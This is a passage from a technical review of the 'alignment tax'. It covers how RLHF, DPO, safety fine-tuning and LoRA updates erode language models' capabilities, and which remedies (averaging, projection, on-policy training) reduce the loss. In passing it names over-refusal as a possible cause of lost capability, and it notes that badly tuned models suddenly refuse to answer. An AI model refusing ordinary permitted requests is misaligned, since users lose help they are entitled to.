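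Lin and colleagues compared averaging with stopping early, penalising changes to the weights or the outputs, using LoRA and, in PPO runs, raising the KL penalty. All of these methods reduced the alignment tax but also lowered reward somewhat. Averaging gave the best trade-off in nearly every setting. Replaying pretraining text, the remedy used for InstructGPT, beat averaging only on reading, even with up to four times as much replayed text as RLHF data. The researchers suggest that this was still too small a sample of the pretraining text to cover everything worth preserving.

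They recommend an α of 0.2, which keeps only a fifth of the change that RLHF made, and report that this setting reduced the tax without hurting alignment. They also found that averaging only the first third of the network's layers could improve both reading and reward. At least part of the tax could therefore be avoided without losing the behaviour that raters wanted.

The gains from averaging were smaller in a stronger model. Zephyr-7B-β is an open chat model with 7 billion weights, trained with DPO. When Lin and colleagues averaged it with its earlier version, using different values of α for different layers, its reading score rose from 37.5 to 38.9 and its translation score from 36.6 to 37.2. Commonsense accuracy rose by only 0.2 points. The full tax may have been larger than the amount averaging recovered.

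A badly tuned run can damage a model much more. In Lin and colleagues' PPO experiments, a β below 0.05 made the model collapse before it reached the highest available reward, and it would suddenly refuse to answer or write incomplete sentences. These failures are obvious, so a developer would probably catch them before release.

### Safety training of current models

Much recent work on the alignment tax concerns safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. These experiments often start from a released model that already follows instructions, so they are more like an update to a deployed chatbot than the InstructGPT experiments were. But their training prompts are less like everyday user prompts, few of which are dangerous.

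Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, found very large losses, although they used supervised fine-tuning rather than preference training. They trained s1.1-32B, an open reasoning model that writes out a long chain of thought before answering, for five passes over 1,000 harmful questions with refusals. One of the two datasets, DirectRefusal, put a short, fixed passage of thinking before each refusal. The other, a sample from SafeChain, contained long reasoning.

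The tests were AIME 2024 and MATH-500, which cover mathematics, and GPQA, which covers graduate-level science. Average accuracy fell from 63.4 percent to 56.3 percent after training on SafeChain and to 32.5 percent after training on DirectRefusal. The share of harmful answers fell from 60.4 percent to 30.8 percent with SafeChain and to 0.8 percent with DirectRefusal. The DirectRefusal run took only ten minutes on eight processors.

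After DirectRefusal training, s1.1-32B scored below the 40.8 percent average of Qwen-32B-instruct, the ordinary chat model it was built from. The training probably taught the model to stop reasoning at length, since none of the examples contained long reasoning. It seems less likely that ten minutes of training on refusals erased the model's mathematical ability. Testing it with a prompt that forced it to reason at length would help show which explanation is right.

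The source of the data mattered too. Training on SafeChain lowered the GPQA score of another reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, by only 1 point, compared with 7 points for s1.1-32B. Huang and colleagues suggest that the damage was smaller because SafeChain's text came from a related DeepSeek model and so resembled this model's own output. Short reasoning is not always harmful. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites a study in which safety data with shorter reasoning gave a better balance between safety and reasoning.

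### Removing the harmful part of an update

If damage comes from interference through shared weights, a developer should be able to prevent some of it by removing the part of each update that affects other abilities. In the two-weight model from the previous section, training on the easy prompt moved the weights by (0.5, 0), which also raised the hard prompt's output by 0.3. Subtracting 0.3 times the hard prompt's features, (0.6, 0.8), from this update leaves (0.32, −0.24). The hard prompt's output then changes by 0.6 × 0.32 − 0.8 × 0.24 = 0, while the easy prompt's output still rises by 0.32, or 64 percent of its original increase.

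Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, do this in full-size language models. They calculate the directions in which a weight change would alter the model's performance on small sets of general examples. They then remove those directions from each safety update:

g̃ = g − U(Uᵀg),

where g is the original update and the columns of U are the protected directions. The directions shift as the model changes, so the method recalculates them every few steps. About 100 to 200 examples of each protected ability were enough.

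They tested the method on Llama3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using 10,000 examples from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset of judgments about which responses are safer and more helpful. Ordinary DPO lowered Llama's score on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, from 67.3 to 41.2 percent, while DPO with projection lowered it to 63.8 percent. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, ordinary DPO lowered Llama's score by about 5 points, and projection recovered all of them.

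The protection had costs. Llama's score for resisting harmful requests on StrongReject, a safety test, was 85.9 percent with projection and 97.7 percent without it. In a comparison using supervised fine-tuning, projection raised the training time from 1 hour 49 minutes to 2 hours 56 minutes. Mixing general data into the training took longer still, at over 4 hours. Under DPO, that mixture preserved Llama's general abilities well but left its StrongReject score at 57.3 percent, almost the same as before the safety training. It seems to have protected the model partly by preventing it from learning much. (A developer can also choose the preference data itself to limit the damage, which is the approach of *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026).)

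Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, impose a stricter condition. They run 1,000 general examples through the model and record the inputs that reach each weight matrix W, which they collect in a matrix K. They then allow only changes Δ for which ΔK = 0. This gives

(W + Δ)K = WK,

so the matrix produces the same outputs as before on those inputs. In practice, hardly any direction is completely unused, so the method also allows changes in directions that the general examples use very little.

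In one experiment, they trained models for safety with GRPO in three ways: with no protection against capability loss, with a KL penalty, and with the null-space constraint instead. Without protection, the models became safe but lost much of their general capability. The KL penalty prevented most of that loss but also blocked much of the safety gain. The null-space constraint largely avoided both problems. It also changed the weights more than either alternative, which is more evidence that the size of a weight change is a poor measure of capability loss.

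Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, apply projection to reasoning models. They project the safety update only when it conflicts with the reasoning update, and they train on mathematics and coding problems alongside the safety data. They compared their method with plain GRPO on five tests of mathematics, coding and knowledge.

The table shows representative results from the three papers. GSM8K is a test of school mathematics.

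| Study | Model | Unprotected training | Test | Before | After | With projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun, Zhang and colleagues | Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | DPO | IFEval | 67.3 | 41.2 | 63.8 |
| Sun, Zhang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | DPO | IFEval | 64.3 | 63.2 | 63.4 |
| Niu and colleagues | Llama3-8B-Instruct | DPO | GSM8K | 75.4 | 62.6 | 76.4 |
| Niu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | DPO | GSM8K | 81.7 | 80.7 | 82.0 |
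| Sun, Liu and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | GRPO | Average of five | 65.5 | 61.8 | 64.8 |
| Sun, Liu and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | GRPO | Average of five | 73.4 | 72.5 | 73.8 |

The last column does not isolate the effect of projection in every row. Niu and colleagues' protected models were trained with GRPO, whereas the unprotected ones in the table were trained with DPO. When Sun, Liu and colleagues removed only the projection from their method, the 7-billion-weight model's score fell from 93.1 to 90.6 percent on MATH-500 and from 33.7 to 32.5 percent on LiveCodeBench, a coding test. The original model had scored 39.8 percent on LiveCodeBench, so it lost 6 points even with the full method, a loss that the table's average does not show.

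In both studies that trained Llama and Qwen models on the same data, Llama lost far more capability. One likely reason is that the training changed Llama more. In Sun, Zhang and colleagues' experiment, DPO raised Llama's StrongReject score by 41 points and Qwen's by 19. In Niu and colleagues' experiment, DPO on safety labels cut Llama's rate of harmful answers on the SORRY-Bench test from 34 to 15 percent but barely changed Qwen's. This fits Lin and colleagues' finding that, within a single training run, larger gains in reward came with larger losses of capability. If training was ineffective on a Qwen model, a small loss therefore does not show that Qwen models are resistant to damage.

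A single poorly suited round of preference training can make a model both less capable and less safe. SafeRLHF, one of the RLHF methods that Niu and colleagues used for comparison, cut Qwen's score on the MATH test from 74.8 to 44.6 percent and made the model less safe on five of seven safety tests.

These results support the interference mechanism, because blocking updates in the directions used by general tasks often prevents much of the loss. They don't show that interference causes all of the loss, and Sun, Zhang and colleagues list other possible causes, including poor data, badly chosen objectives and a tendency to refuse too often.

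### Losses that accuracy scores miss

A model can keep its test scores and still become less useful. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* gives one example, a loss of calibration. A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, so about 80 percent of the answers it gives an 80 percent probability are correct. The training after pretraining barely changed GPT-4's exam average, but on a set of MMLU questions, the average gap between its probabilities and its accuracy grew from 0.7 to 7.4 percentage points. A program that used these probabilities to decide which answers a person should check would have worked worse after that training.

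Preference training can also make a model's responses more alike. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) compared supervised fine-tuning with RLHF on summarising and following instructions. RLHF generalised better to new kinds of input but greatly reduced the variety of responses to the same prompt. On some measures, responses to different prompts also became more similar.

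Most tests score one answer per question, so they miss this loss. Suppose a model has a 30 percent chance of solving each of two problems on any attempt. After training, it always solves the first and never the second. Its average score on a single attempt rises from 30 to 50 percent. But with ten attempts at each problem, the original model has a 97 percent chance of solving each one at least once, while the trained model still solves only the first. A user who asks for ten story ideas or retries a failed program might notice the decline even though the benchmark score improved.

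This example is extreme, but Tomihari's results with many attempts per prompt were consistent with it. However, less variety is sometimes useful. If a question has one correct answer, most users want the model to give it every time, and RLHF improves reliability partly by making bad responses rarer.

### When preference training raises scores

In several experiments the alignment tax was negative, meaning general scores went up. Bai and colleagues' large models improved on tests that gave no examples in the prompt. Niu and colleagues tested BFPO, which trains on a mixture of safety and general data. It raised Llama's GSM8K score from 75.4 to 78.3 percent and Qwen's from 81.7 to 83.9 percent, although Qwen lost about 1.5 points on olympiad problems.

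Open training recipes provide a broader view because their makers release a model and its scores after each stage. *Tulu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024), from the Allen Institute for AI, reports that a model with 8 billion weights averaged 60.4 across a set of tests after supervised fine-tuning, 64.4 after DPO, and 64.8 after a last stage of reinforcement learning that rewarded answers a program could check. During DPO, the score on the MATH test rose from 31.5 to 42.0 percent, but the score on HumanEval, a coding test, fell from 86.2 to 83.9 percent. The institute also released a model from each stage of its later Olmo 3 (2025), which follows the same sequence, so outsiders can repeat the comparison with a newer system.

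These results show that preference training does not always make a model less capable. They are weaker evidence about training on everyday requests, because these developers chose their data to improve the abilities they tested. The *Tulu 3* prompts, for example, included mathematics and coding problems as well as ordinary chat.

A model can score higher on a test without gaining any ability. Many tests require answers in a particular format, so a model that follows instructions better loses fewer points for getting the format wrong. Suppose a model can solve 70 percent of a set of math problems but puts its answer where the scoring program can find it only 80 percent of the time. It will score about 56 percent. If training raises that 80 percent to 95, the score will rise to about 67 percent, even though the model is no better at math.

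Bai and colleagues' results fit this explanation. RLHF improved their large models' performance when the prompt contained no examples but not when it contained a few. Examples show a model what form the answer should take, which is much of the help that RLHF would otherwise provide. They also found that RLHF improved the programming scores of models already trained on code, and thought better instruction-following was the likely reason.

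Likewise, if better instruction-following does not count as new capability, then a drop on IFEval like Llama's does not by itself prove that the model lost knowledge or reasoning ability.

### From one round to many

These experiments show that claim 4 is true of some updates and false of others. They provide much less evidence about claim 5, that the losses add up. A model that loses 2 points in one round might lose 2 more in the next, or it might lose almost nothing because it already behaves as raters want. It could also lose more if the first round left many correct answers with only small margins of the kind Su and Zhang tracked.

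The losses that matter most to the hypothesis may also be too small for these experiments to detect. Niu and colleagues report a spread of about 1.2 points in Llama's GSM8K score. An update that lowered the score by 0.3 points would be hard to distinguish from no change, yet a year of weekly updates could lower it by over 15 points if every loss were permanent and the losses added up. Larger tests and question-by-question comparisons can detect smaller changes. Bai and colleagues tried updating their models about once a week, but their comparison of small and large models measures the overall effect of RLHF, not the effect of each update.

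Single-round results also don't show whether a remedy will keep working. Suppose each round of training moves the weights by one unit in the same direction, and the developer then uses weight averaging, giving the newly trained model a weight α of 0.2. If the developer averages each new model with the previous release, every round adds 0.2 units, and the model has moved by 4 units after twenty rounds. If the developer averages with the original model instead, each round shrinks the earlier changes along with the new one, and the total never exceeds 0.25 units. Both procedures give the same model after the first round, so a single-round experiment can't distinguish them.

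## Experiments comparing reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning

Since 2025, several teams have compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, where the model imitates example responses. In most of their experiments, reinforcement learning caused much less forgetting. These results count against Alecco's decision to blame RLHF in particular, which implies that reinforcement learning does more harm than other kinds of training.

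### Forgetting at equal gains

Training that teaches a model almost nothing about a new task usually does little damage to its earlier abilities, so a fair comparison needs models that have learned the new task equally well. Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of models with each method, varying settings such as the learning rate. They plotted each model's score on the new task against its score on earlier abilities and compared the best trade-offs each method achieved.

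They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open chat model, on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools. In a fourth experiment, they taught a robot-control model to pick up a can in a simulator. They used GRPO for reinforcement learning on the language tasks, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure and no KL penalty. In supervised fine-tuning for mathematics and chemistry, the model learned to imitate correct solutions by stronger models. They measured what the language model had forgotten with six standard tests, including MMLU, IFEval and a coding test.

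Reinforcement learning improved the model at the new task while hardly changing its scores on tests of earlier abilities, but supervised fine-tuning improved it only when it lost some of those abilities. In mathematics, even small gains from supervised fine-tuning came with sharp losses. The researchers found the same trade-off when they repeated the supervised chemistry training on models with 7 and 14 billion weights.

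Some of these losses could have come from superficial changes, such as a new answer format. To check for deeper changes, the researchers compared how the original and trained models internally represented random Wikipedia paragraphs. On a scale where 1 means a perfect match with the original, the model trained with reinforcement learning scored 0.94 and the one trained with supervised fine-tuning scored 0.56. Supervised fine-tuning had therefore changed how the network processed unrelated text, which a new answer format alone would not easily explain.

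### Distance from the starting model

Shenfeld and colleagues then looked for a measurement that would predict forgetting regardless of training method. The best they found was the KL divergence between the starting and trained models on the new task's prompts. They averaged it over responses from the starting model, whereas the usual RLHF penalty averages over responses from the model being trained.

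The researchers did most of this work on a very small image network, because reinforcement learning on language models takes a lot of computation. The network first learned to recognise items of clothing and to classify handwritten digits as odd or even. It gave its odd-or-even answer as a digit, and any digit of the right kind counted, so "4" was correct for a picture of an 8. The researchers then trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing. A curve based only on KL divergence accounted for 96 percent of the variation in forgetting, and the same curve fitted both training methods. In the language models, a similar curve accounted for 71 percent.

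Because the network was simple, the researchers could also calculate which correct labels would change it the least. Supervised fine-tuning on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. The damage therefore depends on how far the examples are from what the model would have produced anyway, not on imitation itself.

### Whose responses the model learns from

Reinforcement learning usually trains on-policy, on responses that the current version of the model has just written. Supervised fine-tuning is usually offline, using a fixed set of responses, often written by people or another model. Reinforcement learning also makes bad responses less likely, while supervised fine-tuning only makes good ones more likely. Either difference could explain the gap in forgetting, so Shenfeld and colleagues tested all four combinations on the chemistry questions.

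| Source of responses | Correct responses only | Correct and incorrect responses |
|---|---|---|
| Current model (on-policy) | 1–0 Reinforce | GRPO |
| Fixed set (offline) | Supervised fine-tuning | SimPO |

In 1–0 Reinforce, the model writes responses and then imitates the correct ones. SimPO, a preference method related to DPO, was used here to teach the model to prefer correct responses to incorrect ones that another model had written. The results depended on the source of the responses, with 1–0 Reinforce behaving much like GRPO and SimPO much like supervised fine-tuning. The on-policy methods also reached the same accuracy with a smaller KL divergence. This is good evidence that on-policy data matters, though it comes from one task and one small model.

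A small example shows why on-policy training might keep a model close to its original behaviour. Suppose a model gives the correct answers A 40 percent of the time and B 10 percent of the time, and the wrong answers C and D the rest of the time. If training keeps only the correct responses, A remains four times as common as B, so the model should now answer A 80 percent of the time and B 20 percent. The KL divergence of the new distribution from the old is log 2, about 0.69.

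If a model answers a question with A 40% of the time and B 10% of the time, and both are correct, it can be trained to always answer correctly in several ways. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that the way with the lowest KL divergence from the original model keeps the correct answers in their original proportions. Always answering A gives a divergence of 0.92 nats. If a supervised dataset happens to contain only B, a model that imitates it perfectly reaches 2.30 nats and is no more accurate.

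Reinforcement learning makes this kind of change gradually, over many rounds of sampling, and can't move the model towards a response it never writes. The researchers prove that, under idealised conditions and with a pass-or-fail reward, the process ends at the model closest to the starting model that always succeeds. Real neural networks don't meet all of those conditions, so the proof helps explain why training tends towards this result but doesn't guarantee it.

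### A second study and a weaker correlation

*Retaining by Doing* reports similar experiments on Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion weights. The researchers trained each model on IFEval, MMLU or Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. They then tested it on the other two and on mathematics and safety. For supervised fine-tuning, the models imitated correct responses from a Llama model with 70 billion weights. The table gives the results for the larger models in percentage points, with a negative loss meaning an improvement.

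| Model | Trained on | Supervised: gain | Supervised: loss elsewhere | GRPO: gain | GRPO: loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

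GRPO improved the models' instruction following less than supervised fine-tuning did, so the IFEval rows don't compare the two methods at equal gains. But on Countdown, GRPO produced much larger gains than supervised fine-tuning, with no loss on other tasks.

The researchers also used AlpacaEval, which compares a model's answers to chat requests with GPT-4's. Llama-3.1-8B won 41.6 percent of these comparisons before training and between 41.2 and 43.1 percent after GRPO. It won none after supervised fine-tuning on Countdown, which suggests that the model had started answering ordinary requests as if they were number puzzles. That would be a change in behavior more than a loss of knowledge.

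*Retaining by Doing* also attributes reinforcement learning's lower forgetting to on-policy data. Removing the KL penalty made little difference, except when Llama models trained on IFEval. Supervised fine-tuning on correct responses that the model had written before training began still caused severe forgetting, but it caused little or no forgetting when the model wrote new responses at the start of each pass through the prompts. A developer may therefore get most of the benefit without generating new responses at every training step.

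The study found a much weaker link between forgetting and KL divergence, with a correlation of 0.52, so a linear fit explains only about 27 percent of the variation. When the smallest Llama model trained on MMLU by imitating its own earlier responses, the divergence was 39 and its performance on other tasks fell by 34.6 points. When it imitated the larger model's responses, the divergence was 48 but performance fell by only 28.9 points. After GRPO on Countdown, the divergence was 71 and the model's performance on other tasks did not fall.

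The two studies' figures are not directly comparable. The correlation of 0.52 pools different models and tasks, and long responses can build up more divergence than short ones. Model size may also matter, since larger models lost less helpfulness and safety as KL divergence grew in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*. So although KL divergence helps explain why some methods cause less forgetting than others, no single value shows that an update is safe, and developers still have to test the model's old abilities.

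### When reinforcement learning forgets

*Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training* (Lai, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) trained a Qwen vision-language model on seven tasks in a row. By the end, accuracy had fallen from its peak by an average of 10.4 points per task with supervised fine-tuning and 2.3 points with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, supervised fine-tuning lowered the score from 47.5 to 30.6 percent, while GRPO raised it to 48.3 percent.

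Another on-policy algorithm, ReMax, lowered the same score to 35.4 percent. But when the prompt did not ask for step-by-step reasoning, the ReMax model scored 41.0 percent, one point higher than the original model with that prompt. Training seems to have damaged the model's step-by-step reasoning more than its knowledge of the subjects.

Lai and colleagues think GRPO forgets less because it makes no update when all of its sampled answers earn the same reward, whereas supervised fine-tuning always pushes the model towards the given answer. *Retaining by Doing* disputes this, because a simpler algorithm without GRPO's advantage calculation also caused little forgetting in most of its tests. Lai and colleagues' comparison also has two weaknesses. They used a learning rate ten times higher for supervised fine-tuning, and GRPO learned much less on some tasks. On questions about medical images,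 for example, GRPO reached 41.3 percent, while supervised fine-tuning reached 62.2 percent.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, suspected that such experiments were too easy because the datasets were two to seven years older than the model, which might have seen similar material in pretraining. They trained a newer Qwen model on five recent tasks, including navigation and reading financial charts. Reinforcement learning still harmed the model's general performance, but less than supervised fine-tuning did. The model's average on 11 general tests fell from 59.5 to 44.9 percent after supervised fine-tuning, and to between 50.9 and 53.1 percent after three kinds of reinforcement learning.

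Luo and colleagues argue that forgetting depends on how far the model's behaviour moves on the old tasks, so divergence on a new task is a good guide only if the tasks are similar. They prove that the fall in average reward on an old task is at most

B × √(H × D / 2),

where B is the largest possible difference in reward, H is the maximum response length in tokens, and D is the average KL divergence per token on the old task. If a correct answer earns 1, responses have at most 200 tokens and D is 0.0001, accuracy can fall by no more than 10 percentage points. The actual fall could be much smaller.

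In *Simple Recipe Works*, Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026) taught robot-control models a series of tasks in simulation and also found that on-policy training was not enough by itself to prevent forgetting. With a large pretrained model, on-policy reinforcement learning and LoRA, their measure of forgetting was only 0.3 points. It rose to 78.7 with supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning, 40.9 without LoRA, and 11.4 with a much smaller network. Each change also destroyed nearly all of the model's ability to do tasks it had not practised. However, Lai and colleagues updated all of their model's weights with GRPO and saw little forgetting, so LoRA is not always necessary.

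Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) present the most serious challenge to the on-policy explanation in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*. They point out that comparisons of reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning change several things at once, including the objective and the amount of feedback per response. To change only which model wrote the responses, they used distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to match a larger "teacher" model's probabilities for each next token.

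The source of the responses had little effect on forgetting, but the learning rate had a large effect. At a rate of 0.00001, the students' average score on other tests changed by at most 1.3 points. At five times that rate, it fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points. With one of the two objectives tested, the students learned the new task just as well at the lower rate. These students had at most 1.5 billion weights.

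The results may be compatible with those of Shenfeld and colleagues. In distillation, the student moves towards another model's behaviour even when it trains on text it wrote itself, because the teacher still provides the target for each next token, whereas in reinforcement learning the model trains towards its own successful responses. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) similarly argues that when a model acts as its own teacher, on-policy training will still move it further than necessary if the teacher's preferences among correct answers differ from the original model's.

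However, a low learning rate doesn't always solve the problem. In *Retaining by Doing*, it reduced forgetting in ordinary supervised fine-tuning, but the models learned less of the new task, even with more passes through the data. The students in the distillation experiments saw the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, and this richer feedback may have let them learn in smaller steps.

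### What this means for RLHF and DPO

In standard RLHF, the model writes new responses throughout training, so RLHF resembles the on-policy methods that usually caused less forgetting. DPO in its original form learns from a fixed set of comparisons between responses (*Explicit Preference Optimization*, 2025). According to *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), DPO does not depend on how those responses were generated, so a developer can use comparisons that are months old or that include responses from another company's model. Training on such comparisons probably carries a greater risk of forgetting than standard RLHF.

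The closest evidence is the SimPO experiment, but DPO might do better than SimPO because it measures changes relative to a reference model, which SimPO lacks, and often trains on comparisons that include that model's own responses. *Thomson* (2026), one group of developers' account of training a large model, reports that simple supervised fine-tuning quickly reduced general capability, even with a broad mixture of data, and that DPO caused much less forgetting. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) describes a way to bring DPO closer to on-policy training, in which the current model writes a new batch of responses before DPO starts or resumes. This avoids the computation needed to generate responses continuously.

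These findings apply only partly to RLHF, because nearly all of the reinforcement learning experiments used rewards that a program could check. A reward model, by contrast, can score one correct answer above another. In the example with four answers, if a reward model gives A a score of 1.0 and B a score of 1.1, then without a KL penalty the language model gets the most reward by answering B every time. The resulting divergence is 2.30, the same as if it had imitated a dataset containing only B. With a KL penalty and a β of 1, the best trade-off between reward and penalty keeps A about 3.6 times as likely as B. The penalty may therefore matter more in RLHF than it did in these experiments.

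RLHF has also caused capability losses despite using on-policy data, as in InstructGPT and in Lin and colleagues' OpenLLaMA model. The comparisons with supervised fine-tuning give no reason to single out reinforcement learning as the harmful part of RLHF, but they don't show that RLHF on everyday requests is harmless.

These experiments also suggest that the risk of forgetting could depend on how a company uses its customers' ratings. If it trains on ratings of the current model's responses soon after collecting them, the data is close to on-policy. Training becomes increasingly offline if the company keeps reusing old ratings while the model changes, which probably increases the risk.

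## Experiments with LoRA, once and in sequence

A single LoRA run usually causes less forgetting than full fine-tuning on the same data. The hypothesis assumes repeated LoRA updates, however, and in several experiments a series of runs did serious damage. The amount of damage depended on the strength of the updates and on what the researchers did with each adapter, the pair of small matrices that LoRA trains.

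### What one run costs

The standard comparison of LoRA with full fine-tuning is *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, by Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024). They trained Llama-2-7B, an open base model with 7 billion weights, on programming and on mathematics. Some runs used up to 20 billion tokens of raw code or mathematical web pages. Others used questions and answers, totaling 73 million tokens for programming and 103 million for mathematics. For each dataset, the team tested full fine-tuning and LoRA at ranks 16, 64 and 256.

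The researchers used HumanEval and GSM8K to measure what the models had learned. To measure forgetting, they averaged accuracy on three tests that the training did not target: HellaSwag and WinoGrande, which cover common sense, and ARC-Challenge, which covers school science.

LoRA had a clear advantage in programming. After training on the question-and-answer data, the average on the three untargeted tests was 41.4 percent with full fine-tuning and 50.9 percent with a rank-64 adapter. LoRA had almost no advantage in mathematics, where the averages after 16 passes through the data were 55.9 percent with full fine-tuning and 56.7 percent with a rank-256 adapter.

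LoRA forgot less partly because it learned less. After four passes through the programming questions, HumanEval scores were 35.8 percent at rank 16, 41.7 percent at rank 64 and 49.8 percent at rank 256. Only the rank-256 adapter matched the best score from full fine-tuning, 49.7 percent, and it still forgot less than full fine-tuning did. LoRA therefore had the better trade-off between learning and forgetting in programming, but full fine-tuning had the better trade-off on the mathematics questions.

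Biderman and colleagues also ran an experiment closer to the hypothesis, using Tülu-v2-mix, a general dataset that includes multi-turn conversations. LoRA and full fine-tuning both clearly improved on the base model, and LoRA matched full fine-tuning on chat quality, GSM8K and MMLU. After six passes through the data, LoRA had also forgotten less than full fine-tuning. But a base model has much more to gain from such data than a finished chatbot, so this result doesn't show that updating a finished chatbot would be as harmless.

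A single LoRA run can still cause noticeable forgetting. In *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025), ordinary LoRA training substantially lowered a model's performance on material it had learned earlier. Penalizing departures from the original model reduced that drop by about 4 percentage points.

### How much a small adapter can learn

If LoRA protects a model by limiting what it can learn, the protection may not extend to reinforcement learning, which needs very little capacity. *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, compared full fine-tuning with adapters of rank 1 to 512 on Llama and Qwen models. In supervised fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets, LoRA learned as well as full fine-tuning if the adapters covered all the layers and the learning rate was about ten times higher. Low-rank adapters fell behind once the dataset exceeded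 their capacity. In reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, even rank-1 adapters matched full fine-tuning.

The article explains this by comparing the information from training with the size of the adapter. In one experiment, the model made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 problems. If each attempt yields one bit, recording whether it was right or wrong, the run provides about 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter for the 8-billion-weight Llama model has about 3 million trainable numbers, nearly ten for every bit.

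Roughly the same reasoning applies to user ratings. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down carries at most one bit, so a million ratings contain at most a million bits about what users prefer. A very small adapter could probably hold a whole preference update, so a low rank would not stop the model from fully learning a bad lesson. Thinking Machines measured only learning, so its experiments do not show how much the models forgot.

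### Intruder dimensions

LoRA also changes weights in a different pattern from full fine-tuning, which may explain some of the damage it does. A weight matrix turns one list of numbers into another. A method called singular value decomposition splits that operation into a sum of simple parts:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part responds to one input pattern, v, and produces one output pattern, u. The number σ, called a singular value, sets the strength of the response. The patterns u and v are called singular vectors, and those with the largest singular values most influence what the matrix does.

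In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) took the ten strongest singular vectors of each fine-tuned matrix and calculated their cosine similarity with every singular vector of the same matrix before fine-tuning. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The researchers called a fine-tuned vector an intruder dimension if its similarity to every original vector was below a chosen threshold.

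In a space with many dimensions, a vector can be unlike every one of the original vectors even though together they span the whole space. In two dimensions, any vector has a similarity of at least 0.71 with one of two perpendicular directions. But with 4,096 perpendicular directions, a vector equally close to all of them has a similarity of only 1/64 with each.

LoRA created intruder dimensions in models trained on code, mathematics, chat and text classification, whereas full fine-tuning almost never did. The number of intruder dimensions had a rank correlation with forgetting of 0.97 in RoBERTa-base, a small text classifier, and 0.59 in Llama-2-7B. With high learning rates, LoRA produced many intruder dimensions and forgot more than full fine-tuning, even in a single run.

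To test whether the intruders caused the forgetting, Shuttleworth and colleagues weakened the strongest one in each matrix after training. In a Llama-2-7B model trained on mathematics at rank 256, reducing these intruders to 30 percent of their strength removed a third of the forgetting, measured by how well the model predicted pretraining text, and lowered its accuracy in mathematics by only 0.1 percent. When they weakened original singular vectors of similar strength, forgetting increased.

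This is good evidence that intruders cause some forgetting. Two thirds of the forgetting remained, although weaker intruders may account for part of that. The repair also had a larger downside at rank 16, where the same reduction removed 46.5 percent of the forgetting but lowered the model's accuracy in mathematics by 15 percent.

### When an update becomes too strong

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *The Intruder Threshold*, worked out how strong an update must be to create an intruder. For each weight matrix they calculated

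s* = θ / (γ × σ₁(BA)),

where θ is a critical strength derived from the original matrix's singular values, σ₁(BA) is the adapter's largest singular value and γ is LoRA's scaling factor. If s* is 2, the update could double in strength before an intruder appeared. If s* is below 1, the trained update has already crossed the line. The prediction was within a factor of two of the measured threshold in 82 percent of cases.

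They then multiplied trained updates by different factors and measured perplexity on Wikipedia text. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

| Strength of the update | Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics, rank 256 | Qwen2.5-7B, instructions, rank 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 6.3 | 6.6 |
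| As trained | 7.2 | 6.7 |
| Double | 13.7 | 6.8 |
| Four times | 15,562 | 7.8 |

Merging four identical updates into a model would have the same effect as multiplying one update by four. Successive updates are never identical, but these figures are more relevant the more similar the updates' directions are. A developer could merge two or three Llama updates with modest losses and then ruin the model with the next, whereas the same number of updates would barely change the Qwen model.

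Susceptibility varied widely between models. With rank-256 adapters, Xie and Alanwar found intruders in 91 percent of the matrices they scanned in Mistral-7B and in none of those in OLMo-2-7B. Halving the learning rate avoided much of the damage to Mistral. Its perplexity rose by 1.12 after the mathematics training instead of 4.71, and its GSM8K score was no lower.

Full fine-tuning avoided intruders because it spread each change over several hundred directions. In the Qwen and Llama models, the strongest part of the change was typically 100 to 200 times too weak to create an intruder. That gives some support to alecco's suspicion of LoRA in particular, since repeated LoRA updates could do a kind of damage that full fine-tuning mostly avoids.

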